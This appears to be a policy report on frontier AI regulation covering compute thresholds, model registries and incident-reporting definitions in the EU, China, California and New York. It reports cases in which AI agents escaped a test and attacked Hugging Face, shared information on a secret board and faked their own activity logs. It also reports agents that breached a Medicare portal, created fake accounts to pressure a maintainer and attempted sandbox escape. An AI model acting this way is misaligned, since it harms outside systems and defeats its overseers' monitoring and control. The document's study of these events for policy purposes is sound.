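The test also uses the previous year's revenue. If a company's revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028, it does not count as a large developer until 2029. A developer could delay this further by postponing sales and using its best model internally, which would leave the public no safer. California's legislators accepted more of this risk when they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They made the change to answer the bill's opponents, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so the same company would face the full set of duties there as soon as it put the model on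 the market.

### Capability tests and official designation

A capability threshold would cover efficient small models that a computation threshold misses. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the standard rises as models improve. But nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Test results also depend on the tester's effort, and a developer could stay under the threshold by testing without the tools that customers will use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, only the computation tests trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts further criteria. In the United States, federal Executive Order 14409 takes the capability approach, using a classified threshold for cyber abilities.

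In the EU, capability currently matters more for exempting models than for bringing them under the rules. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a 2024 model that Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train, is over the EU compute threshold but far behind the best models of 2026. The developer of such a model can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but must supply the evidence and comply with its duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to present systemic risk even if its safeguards are good.

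The European Commission can designate a model that the general rule has missed, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Union's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for designation, such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the kinds of input and output. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models that meet it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

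Officials could use this power to cover the distilled model and the cheaply modified one, if they knew about them. But a developer may not tell them, and one with political influence may persuade them not to cover it. The states have less flexibility. California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust coverage by regulation, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which would require a new statute.

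### Models that never leave the company

The 2026 incidents during testing showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, even if only the developer's staff use it. California's and New York's laws cover a developer once it begins training a model. Large developers' safety frameworks must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The summaries that California requires are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The public report on a model is due only on release. New York's 2025 bill went further by defining "deploy" to include using a model for anything other than training, development or evaluation. A company would have had to publish its safety protocol before using the model internally for other work. The final law dropped that wording.

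It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover models that a company only uses internally. The AI Act places duties on providers that put a model on the European market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. But the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and may require notice before training ends. A company therefore has early duties if it plans to sell a model, but may have none if it plans to keep the model for itself. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical implications have yet to be worked out.

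### How many models and companies pass

Epoch AI keeps a list of large models, whose latest entries date from about mid-2025. It estimates that 33 of them were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and it could not rule out that another 22 were too. The 33 came from about a dozen companies, including ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, as well as the best-known American laboratories. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 x 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 x 10^26, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

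The numbers at the end of 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. Its central forecast for 2030 was 235, within a range of 61 to 528. These totals leave out models that companies never announce and count a model and its later variants as one.

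Far fewer companies than models will pass the state line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions outside the United States and China. As of July 2026, no developer based in any of them had passed 10^26 on published estimates. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both under California's line, though Mistral was over the EU's. If only American and Chinese companies pass the state line, a dozen or so seems a reasonable guess, and fewer will also pass the revenue test.

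### Covering the company instead of the model

If hundreds of models but only a dozen or so companies will soon pass 10^26, it may be easier to regulate the companies. Under entity-based coverage, a company that qualifies has duties for everything it builds, including distilled models and models it never sells. Many of the risks depend on security, staff access and the handling of warnings, which are matters for the whole company. A thief who breaks into its servers can steal a model at 9 x 10^25 as easily as one at 1.1 x 10^26. A company could also train ten models at 9 x 10^25 each, using nine times the state threshold in total, without becoming a frontier developer.

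New York's 2025 bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. That test would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales, but not a company with ten models just below the frontier threshold.

Spending thresholds weaken as chips get cheaper. The bill also required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in computation, except for distilled models, which had the lower $5 million test. 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, as in one of the Commission's worked examples. A model trained with that much computation would qualify at $2 per chip-hour, because it would cost $112 million, but an identical model trained at $1.50 per chip-hour would cost $84 million and not qualify.

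Company-wide coverage would impose paperwork on harmless products if legislators applied every duty to every model, and it would not reach small groups that modify open-weight models. Legislators could address both problems and still keep the computation test, which remains the easiest way to identify the companies early. California and New York could extend the duties on security, internal use and incidents to the capable smaller models of any company the test identifies. Small developers would still need separate rules. In SB 53, the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

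## What developers must register, and what registration achieves

At a minimum, a government can ask frontier developers to identify themselves and describe what they are building. How much power this gives officials depends on whether developers must file before they act and whether the authority can refuse.

Under a notification duty, a developer must tell the authority what it is doing, sometimes in advance and sometimes afterwards, but its right to operate does not depend on the filing. Registration makes filing a condition of operating, but the authority must accept any complete and accurate filing, much as a company registry accepts a new company without judging its business plan. Licensing also lets the authority refuse an application on its merits, which is how states decide who may practise medicine.

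Registration can work like licensing, because officials who cannot refuse a filing may still be able to call it incomplete or leave it unanswered for months. Some licensing schemes are also called registration. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, for example, but it can refuse a product it considers too harmful.

### A registry that customers would help to enforce

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments start with registration. At the time, officials knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and the companies could only guess at one another's work. The registry would cover models at about GPT-4's level or slightly above. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure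 government office, possibly in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Officials would keep these descriptions confidential, and developers would not have to hand over the weights or the data files.

Unusually, the proposal would ban deploying an unregistered model or using its services. A hospital that wanted to buy an AI system would have to ask the seller for proof of registration, and the seller would have to ask the developer. A developer that had not registered would lose customers even without an inspection. Hadfield and colleagues also expected careful companies to register and evasive ones not to, so the police could look more closely at those that hadn't.

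The ban on buying from unregistered developers only works for developers the government can find. It would not affect a company that uses its best model internally and sells nothing, because that company has no customers to ask for proof of registration.

Under the proposal, officials could also shut a model down by de-registering it for an inadequate or deceptive disclosure, since nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model. Although the proposal does not require models to pass a safety test, an official with wide discretion over what counts as "inadequate" would have something close to the power to revoke a licence.

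### What a full registry entry would contain

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the 2023 proposal in detail. Hadfield co-wrote the report, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is not an independent endorsement of their proposal.

A developer would file its legal identity and emergency contacts, the model's size, the computation used to train it, and the amount, type and origin of its training data. It would outline the model's architecture and hardware, describe the security protecting the model, and state which parts were open to the public. It would also explain the model's purpose, how it monitored the model after release, and what its own tests had found. The registry would not require any particular test, because in 2024 no standard test could show that a model was safe.

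Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Similar models could share an entry as a family, so companies would not have to file again for every small revision. A version would need a full new entry if it exceeded the best model in its family by, for example, 20% in size, training data or computation. If the family's largest model took 2 x 10^26 operations to train, a version that took 2.2 x 10^26 would need only its name added, while one that took 2.5 x 10^26 would need a full entry. To stop companies from putting all their models into one family, every member would have to meet the requirements that applied to the most capable one.

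Only approved officials could read the entries, but members of the public could search for a model to see whether it was registered. Business customers would have to check, and a digital certificate or logo would make this easier. McKernon and colleagues compare this duty with those of banks, which must verify their customers, and pharmacies, which must verify that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. Developers that failed to file would also face fines, preferably tied to their turnover.

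The design borrows from several older registries:

- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps lists of food facilities, drugs and medical devices, and gives devices unique identifiers so that it can track them.
- The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, with safety data.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material.
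- The Federal Select Agent Program lists the American organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

These examples show that registration is routine in risky industries, but most of these regulators can do much more than keep a list. The pathogen programme inspects laboratories and runs background checks on key staff, and REACH requires special authorisation for the most worrying substances. An AI registry with no inspections and no power of refusal would lack much of this protection, so the safety record of those industries is weak evidence of how well it would work.

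The older schemes also tend to require registration earlier. Companies must file with the FDA before they test a new drug on people, and with the Environmental Protection Agency before they manufacture a pesticide. McKernon and colleagues chose to require registration at public release instead, because figures filed during development would be less reliable and many experimental models never reach the public. They accepted that a model could do harm during testing, and wanted governments to eventually have information about models in development. That risk looks more important after 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. A registry that waited for public release might have had no entry for the model involved.

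### China's two kinds of filing

China has required companies to file algorithms since March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, applies the duty to recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must file its name, the service's field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching a service. This is a notification requirement, since the company can launch the service before telling the regulator.

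Generative AI services face a stricter process under rules that took effect in August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment as well as a filing, and in practice they wait for the regulator to accept the filing before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu began testing its Ernie Bot with invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services.

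A Chinese technical standard from early 2024 sets demanding thresholds for the self-assessment. The company must have people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then tests the model with questions from a large bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials can test the service themselves before accepting the filing.

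China's regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A company whose filing is rejected has to change its model or stay off the market, so the filing works as a licence, even though the Chinese word for it, *beian*, usually means putting something on record.

China therefore has the most developed example of what a government can learn when it can refuse registration, but it learns mostly about content. McKernon and colleagues describe the registry's main purposes as managing generative AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption. Most of the risks in the 2024 standard concern what a chatbot might say, such as subversive or discriminatory statements. Beijing could learn a great deal from such a filing about a model's political output, but very little about whether the model could escape from a test environment. The 2023 rules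 also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

### European notices and a lapsed American rule

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk. They can continue training while the Commission considers the notice, and they do not need its permission to put the model on the market. The Commission can intervene afterwards, however, by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

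Hadfield and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the Act because it would have put details of foundation models in a public database, where competitors could read them. Under the final law, the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk but must protect trade secrets. The public can learn that a model is on the list without seeing the evidence its developer sent.

The United States came close to requiring companies to report further ahead. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about topics such as security and safety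 test results, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports were too frequent because they would keep constant pressure on developers while adding little safety information beyond a twice-yearly update. That criticism seems weaker now, because six months is a long time in frontier AI and outsiders cannot get a forecast of the next training run from a company's published documents.

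The rule would have given officials advance notice of training runs but no power to stop them. The Commerce Department had not finalised it when President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, and it never took effect. A president can end a registry based on an executive order in a day, which is one reason the American debate has moved to state laws.

### New York's disclosure statement

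Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bans large frontier developers from operating without a current disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027 they must also have paid their share of the cost of administering the law. The ban applies even if only part of the activity takes place in New York, so a company that trains its models in Texas and offers them to customers in Buffalo has to file.

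The statement must give every name under which the developer does business, its main address and the address of each of its offices in the state. It must also name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering questions from the authorities.

A developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years, unless it or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange. In that case it need only name owners of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. The difference is reasonable, since federal securities law already makes holders of more than 5% of a listed company identify themselves. For a private developer, the list of owners may be the most revealing part of the filing. It could show, for instance, that a foreign state's investment fund had bought a large stake and later sold it.

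A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. The listed items do not include the name of a model, so an official could learn that a company had transferred a frontier model without learning from those items which one. The office that receives the statements could require model names, because the section also says a statement must contain "all the information required by the office". A later section of the act, as published by the New York State Senate, deals with the power to make rules.

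The cost-sharing clause makes developers pay for the office that supervises them. New York already funds its regulation of banks and insurers this way, and doing so protects the office from budget cuts. The clause requires companies to pay "pro rata" but does not say in proportion to what. If the office cost $6 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $750,000 each, but if shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the total.

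DIGIT, the new AI watchdog in the state's financial regulator, handles registration and opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. November reports did not identify any company that had already registered, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to. The best evidence of who has registered will be the list of filers that section 1428 requires DIGIT to publish. The law keeps only contact details off that list, so DIGIT may also be free to publish the developers' owners.

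A missing statement costs a developer $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid share. The penalties of up to $3 million mentioned in news coverage apply to lawsuits by the attorney general. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that, as of September, DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman. Staff from the state's financial regulator were already working on the law, and more hires were due. An office of that size can keep a short list of companies up to date, but it would struggle to check hundreds of technical entries of the kind McKernon and colleagues want.

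| Scheme | When the developer files | Can officials refuse? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithms | Within ten working days after launch | Only an incomplete filing | Notification |
| China, generative AI | Before public launch | Yes, in practice | Licensing |
| EU, systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | No, but the Commission can act later | Notification |
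| US proposal of 2024, never in force | Every quarter, covering the next six months | No | Advance notification |
| Registry proposal of 2023 | Before deployment | No safety test, but officials can strike a model off | Registration, with a strong penalty |
| Registry design of 2024 | Before public release | No | Registration |
| New York, from 2027 | Before developing, deploying or operating in the state | Not if the statement is complete and accurate and the company has paid | Registration |

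### What registries have revealed in medicine

Drug trials provide the clearest evidence that official files can reveal what public sources hide. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to send the FDA the plans and results of its trials, including those that went badly. Turner and colleagues' *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had records of 74 trials and considered 38 of them positive, and journals had published all but one of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published in a journal, and another 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's files put the figure at 51%.

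AI companies also choose which test results to publish, so a file of all their results might correct the public's impression in the same way. But the FDA had the results because companies had to submit them before they could sell a drug. A register containing only names and addresses would not have made that correction possible.

A duty to file results is also hard to enforce without such a threat. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report, in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

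A group of leading medical journals had more success when, in 2005, they began refusing papers about unregistered trials. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Some of the rise was a one-off, as researchers hurried to add trials that were already under way. It is still good evidence for the mechanism in the 2023 AI proposal, because the journals made registration a condition of publication, which researchers badly wanted. New York has no equivalent, since a customer there may buy from an unregistered developer without breaking section 1428.

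The two cases also involved different kinds of information. Recording that a trial exists takes little time and reveals little, whereas posting results takes work and may embarrass the sponsor. AI companies will probably behave similarly, filing their names promptly but taking longer to file test results, especially bad ones, unless somebody checks.

### What an AI registry would add

The value of an AI registry depends on which of these designs a government chooses. The 2024 design would have replaced outsiders' rough estimates of training computation with the developers' own figures. It would also have given officials test results and security details that companies do not publish. Under the Commerce Department's rule, officials would have learned of training runs before they began.

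New York's statement will contain much less information. If it had been in force in July 2026, officials who heard about the attack on Hugging Face would have had the name and number of a person at OpenAI responsible for answering them. That would have been useful in an emergency, but the statement would not have described what the agents could do. In New York, that information has to come from other filings, such as the quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk that WRFA lists among large developers' duties.

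Journalists and rivals can also ask why a company known to train very large models is missing from New York's list. But the list does not help them find a company that nobody suspects of training such models, and a well-funded start-up with little revenue can legally be absent.

### Paperwork, hackers and the first step to licensing

"Paperwork" is a fairly accurate description of New York's statement alone, because much of the information it requires is on company websites or in other public records. But filling it in costs very little for a company with revenue above $500 million a year, so the objection is better evidence that the benefit is small than that the burden is large. There is also a legal benefit. McKernon and colleagues point out that ordinary company registration makes a business easier to sue, because it identifies somebody who can accept court papers.

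The objection is stronger against the more detailed designs, which would require dozens of items about each model. A small office could receive thousands of pages that nobody has time to read. The 2024 design acknowledges this danger and responds by limiting the registry to information with a stated purpose, but its list of contents is already long.

Hackers would gain little from New York's register, since its most sensitive contents are telephone numbers and the names of investors. A register of the kind proposed in 2024 could hold descriptions of each developer's security, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the location of important hardware. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that such details could help a thief or saboteur, and recommend strict limits on access and recognised security standards. Both proposals keep the weights, the most valuable thing to steal, out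 of the register, but a hacker who obtained it would still know where to look for them.

A government can reduce the danger by leaving the most sensitive details with the developer and sending an official to read them there. It can also use systems that already handle confidential filings. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation. That would avoid building a new system in a hurry, but each additional state with access would give intruders another way to reach the reports.

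The fear that registration leads to licensing has the most evidence behind it. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a "foundational step" for places where policymakers later want licences. The 2024 report denies that its registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but lists what the registry could make possible, including licensing, compulsory off-switches and limits on access to the most powerful models. In September, before New York's registration portal had opened, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor was talking about requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch".

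China took less than 18 months to go from a filing after launch to a process that companies must clear before launch, which shows that the change can happen quickly. However, the Chinese government did not need the first system to build the second, and it faces few of the courts and opposition parties that would slow down an American state.

American history offers less support for the idea that registration leads to licensing. The FDA was approving drugs decades before ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, opened in 2000. The federal reporting rule of 2024 led to nothing. A legislature that wants licences can create them without a registry, though a registry would make the job easier by identifying whom to license.

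New York's officials cannot refuse a filing on safety grounds without a new statute, but they can already ask for more information, so a longer form is the more likely change in the next few years. A company worried about gradual expansion of the requirements should probably watch what DIGIT adds to the disclosure statement when the first renewals fall due in 2029.

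## What counts as a reportable incident

A register can give officials a developer's contact details, but the developer has to report a problem only if it meets the law's definition of an incident. Several events in 2026 alarmed governments without clearly fitting any of the legal definitions.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The word "incident" has a wide and a narrow sense. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the wide sense, which covers both events that caused real-world harm and near misses. It notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the narrow sense, reserving "AI incident" for an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an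 "AI hazard". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, defines an incident much as the OECD does.

A developer that leaves a model's weights on a poorly protected server has created a hazard. If a thief starts to copy the weights but the connection fails, that is a near miss, which the OECD would probably also class as a hazard. If the thief gets the weights and uses them in an attack that injures someone, everyone would call it an incident.

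The legal terms "serious incident" in Europe and "critical safety incident" in the American states cover much less than "incident" in its broad sense.

### The legal definitions side by side

The laws published by the New York State Senate and the California Legislature list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
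- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

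A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

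Oddly, these thresholds require a developer to report losing control of a model if one person is hurt as a result, but not to report a model that causes $900 million in damage and hurts nobody, unless the deception clause applies. At a hearing on 10 August, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the law left "gaping holes" for a serious cyberattack that did less than $1 billion in damage.

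The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. Its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

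| Element | California and New York | EU AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Weight theft or tampering, catastrophe, loss of control, or deception of the developer | Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Event or series of events involving the development, use or malfunction of AI |
| Harm required | Death or injury, or catastrophic harm; none for deception | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Injury, disrupted infrastructure, breached rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment; none for a hazard |
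| Causal link | The event must cause the harm; in a catastrophe, the model must materially contribute | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect; for a hazard, harm need only be plausible |
| Does testing count? | Yes, but the deception clause excludes tests designed to elicit the deception | Doubtful before the model goes on the market | Yes, as part of development |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Doubtful if the company never sells the model | Yes |
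| Do near misses count? | Only under the deception clause | Generally no | Yes, as hazards |
| Binding? | Yes, from January 2026 in California and January 2027 in New York | Yes | No |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) identifies the deception clause as the only trigger in SB 53 or the AI Act that fully works without confirmed harm. The paper quotes a version of the weight-theft clause that also covers property damage, but that version comes from SB 53's whistleblower section. A theft that causes only property damage may therefore matter for an employee's protection without obliging the company to report it.

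In October 2026, three US federal agencies issued voluntary guidance for developers that defines incidents by what the AI agent does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes their term "control incident". An agent causes a control incident if it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or safeguards for human oversight. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider's attack on the agent was the main cause. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

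### The breach of Hugging Face

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July breach of Hugging Face the most severe incident the company had seen, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they reported in late August. According to an account of their reports in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were secretly sharing information, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

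The investigators covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their numbers therefore describe the agents' conduct fairly well but do not show what OpenAI knew before July.

Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He is clearly right about three of the state's four categories. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and no account of the breach mentions an injury. At the same hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, which makes damage of $1 billion very unlikely.

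It is harder to say whether the deception clause applies. The faked logs look like deception aimed at the company's monitoring. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nonetheless reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

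The answer then depends on whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking another company without instructions is some evidence that it did, but the statute does not specify how much evidence is enough. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. Weeks later, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make AI companies report all cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it leaves unclear how the office read the deception clause.

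New York's definition would have produced the same argument if it had been in force. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI. The event best fits the Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Act's own list is harder to apply because it would require showing serious harm to Hugging Face's property. OpenAI may have sent the notice because it thought it had to, or as a precaution. LawAI says OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident two months earlier, so it is hard to infer how the company interprets the European duty.

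California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to the breach (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

### Three cases with little or no direct harm

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Minor effects do not meet the harm tests in California law, New York law or the AI Act. The deception clause would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice covers only "serious" cybersecurity breaches, which may exclude a breach with minor effects.

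Making the breach reportable would not have solved Australia's problem, because the developer would have reported it to officials in California, New York or Brussels. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Few governments outside the United States and China can demand them from a developer. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the jurisdictions they studied mostly come from older laws, which apply to businesses that use AI, not those that build the models.

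In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. No state or European law required a report, because the model caused no harm and did not deceive Anthropic, but Anthropic told the government anyway. The filings might be a hazard under the OECD's terms if a stray application could plausibly have harmed a real person. Hoefer thinks they look like a control incident under the federal guidance, though a developer could dispute whether incomplete forms are "significant".

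The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July. It recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, so the incident does not meet the harm tests in the state laws or the AI Act.

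The state laws cover deception only when a model directs it at its own developer. Here the model used fake accounts to deceive a stranger, and the British government was running the test. The OECD would probably call the event a hazard, since malicious code in a real project could plausibly harm the project's users. Whether it was a control incident under the federal guidance would depend on the limits the testers had set.

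### The case for covering near misses

GovAI's brief recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the events of 2026 from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had breached and voluntary disclosures by developers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, and GovAI concludes that those laws do not reliably uncover such events.

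A near miss can reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it. A harmless escape from a test may have the same cause as a later one that shuts down a hospital. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for this reason, as Gomez and colleagues note, and international banking rules treat them as information about risk.

Gomez and colleagues add that a developer often sees the dangerous event but not the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may never learn what the thief did with them, and so may not know whether a duty that starts only when somebody is injured applies. The World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require developers to report stolen weights, help with a weapon of mass destruction and loss of control, whether or not any harm is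 known.

The argument for including training, testing and internal use is that new abilities appear there first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Testers may switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. A test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, even though it involves far fewer people.

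The state laws already cover much of this activity. They have no general exemption for tests, and developers reporting an incident in New York must state whether it involved internal use. The harm threshold excludes far more events than the setting does. In the EU, legislators would need to change both the threshold and the settings covered, or at least clarify when the duty to report begins.

Earlier American bills went further. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered some events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. New York's 2025 bill used a similar test before the amendment replaced it with SB 53's. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047's wording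 supports him better than SB 53's does. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Would officials receive too many reports?

A small office could not read a report on every mistake an AI model makes. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The state's disaster agency does not need to investigate mistakes this minor.

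In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, the best-known figure in this debate. Her unnamed sources counted any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including successful and failed attempts to get round safeguards, in tests and in real use. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

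Such a count depends heavily on how many tests a company runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more.

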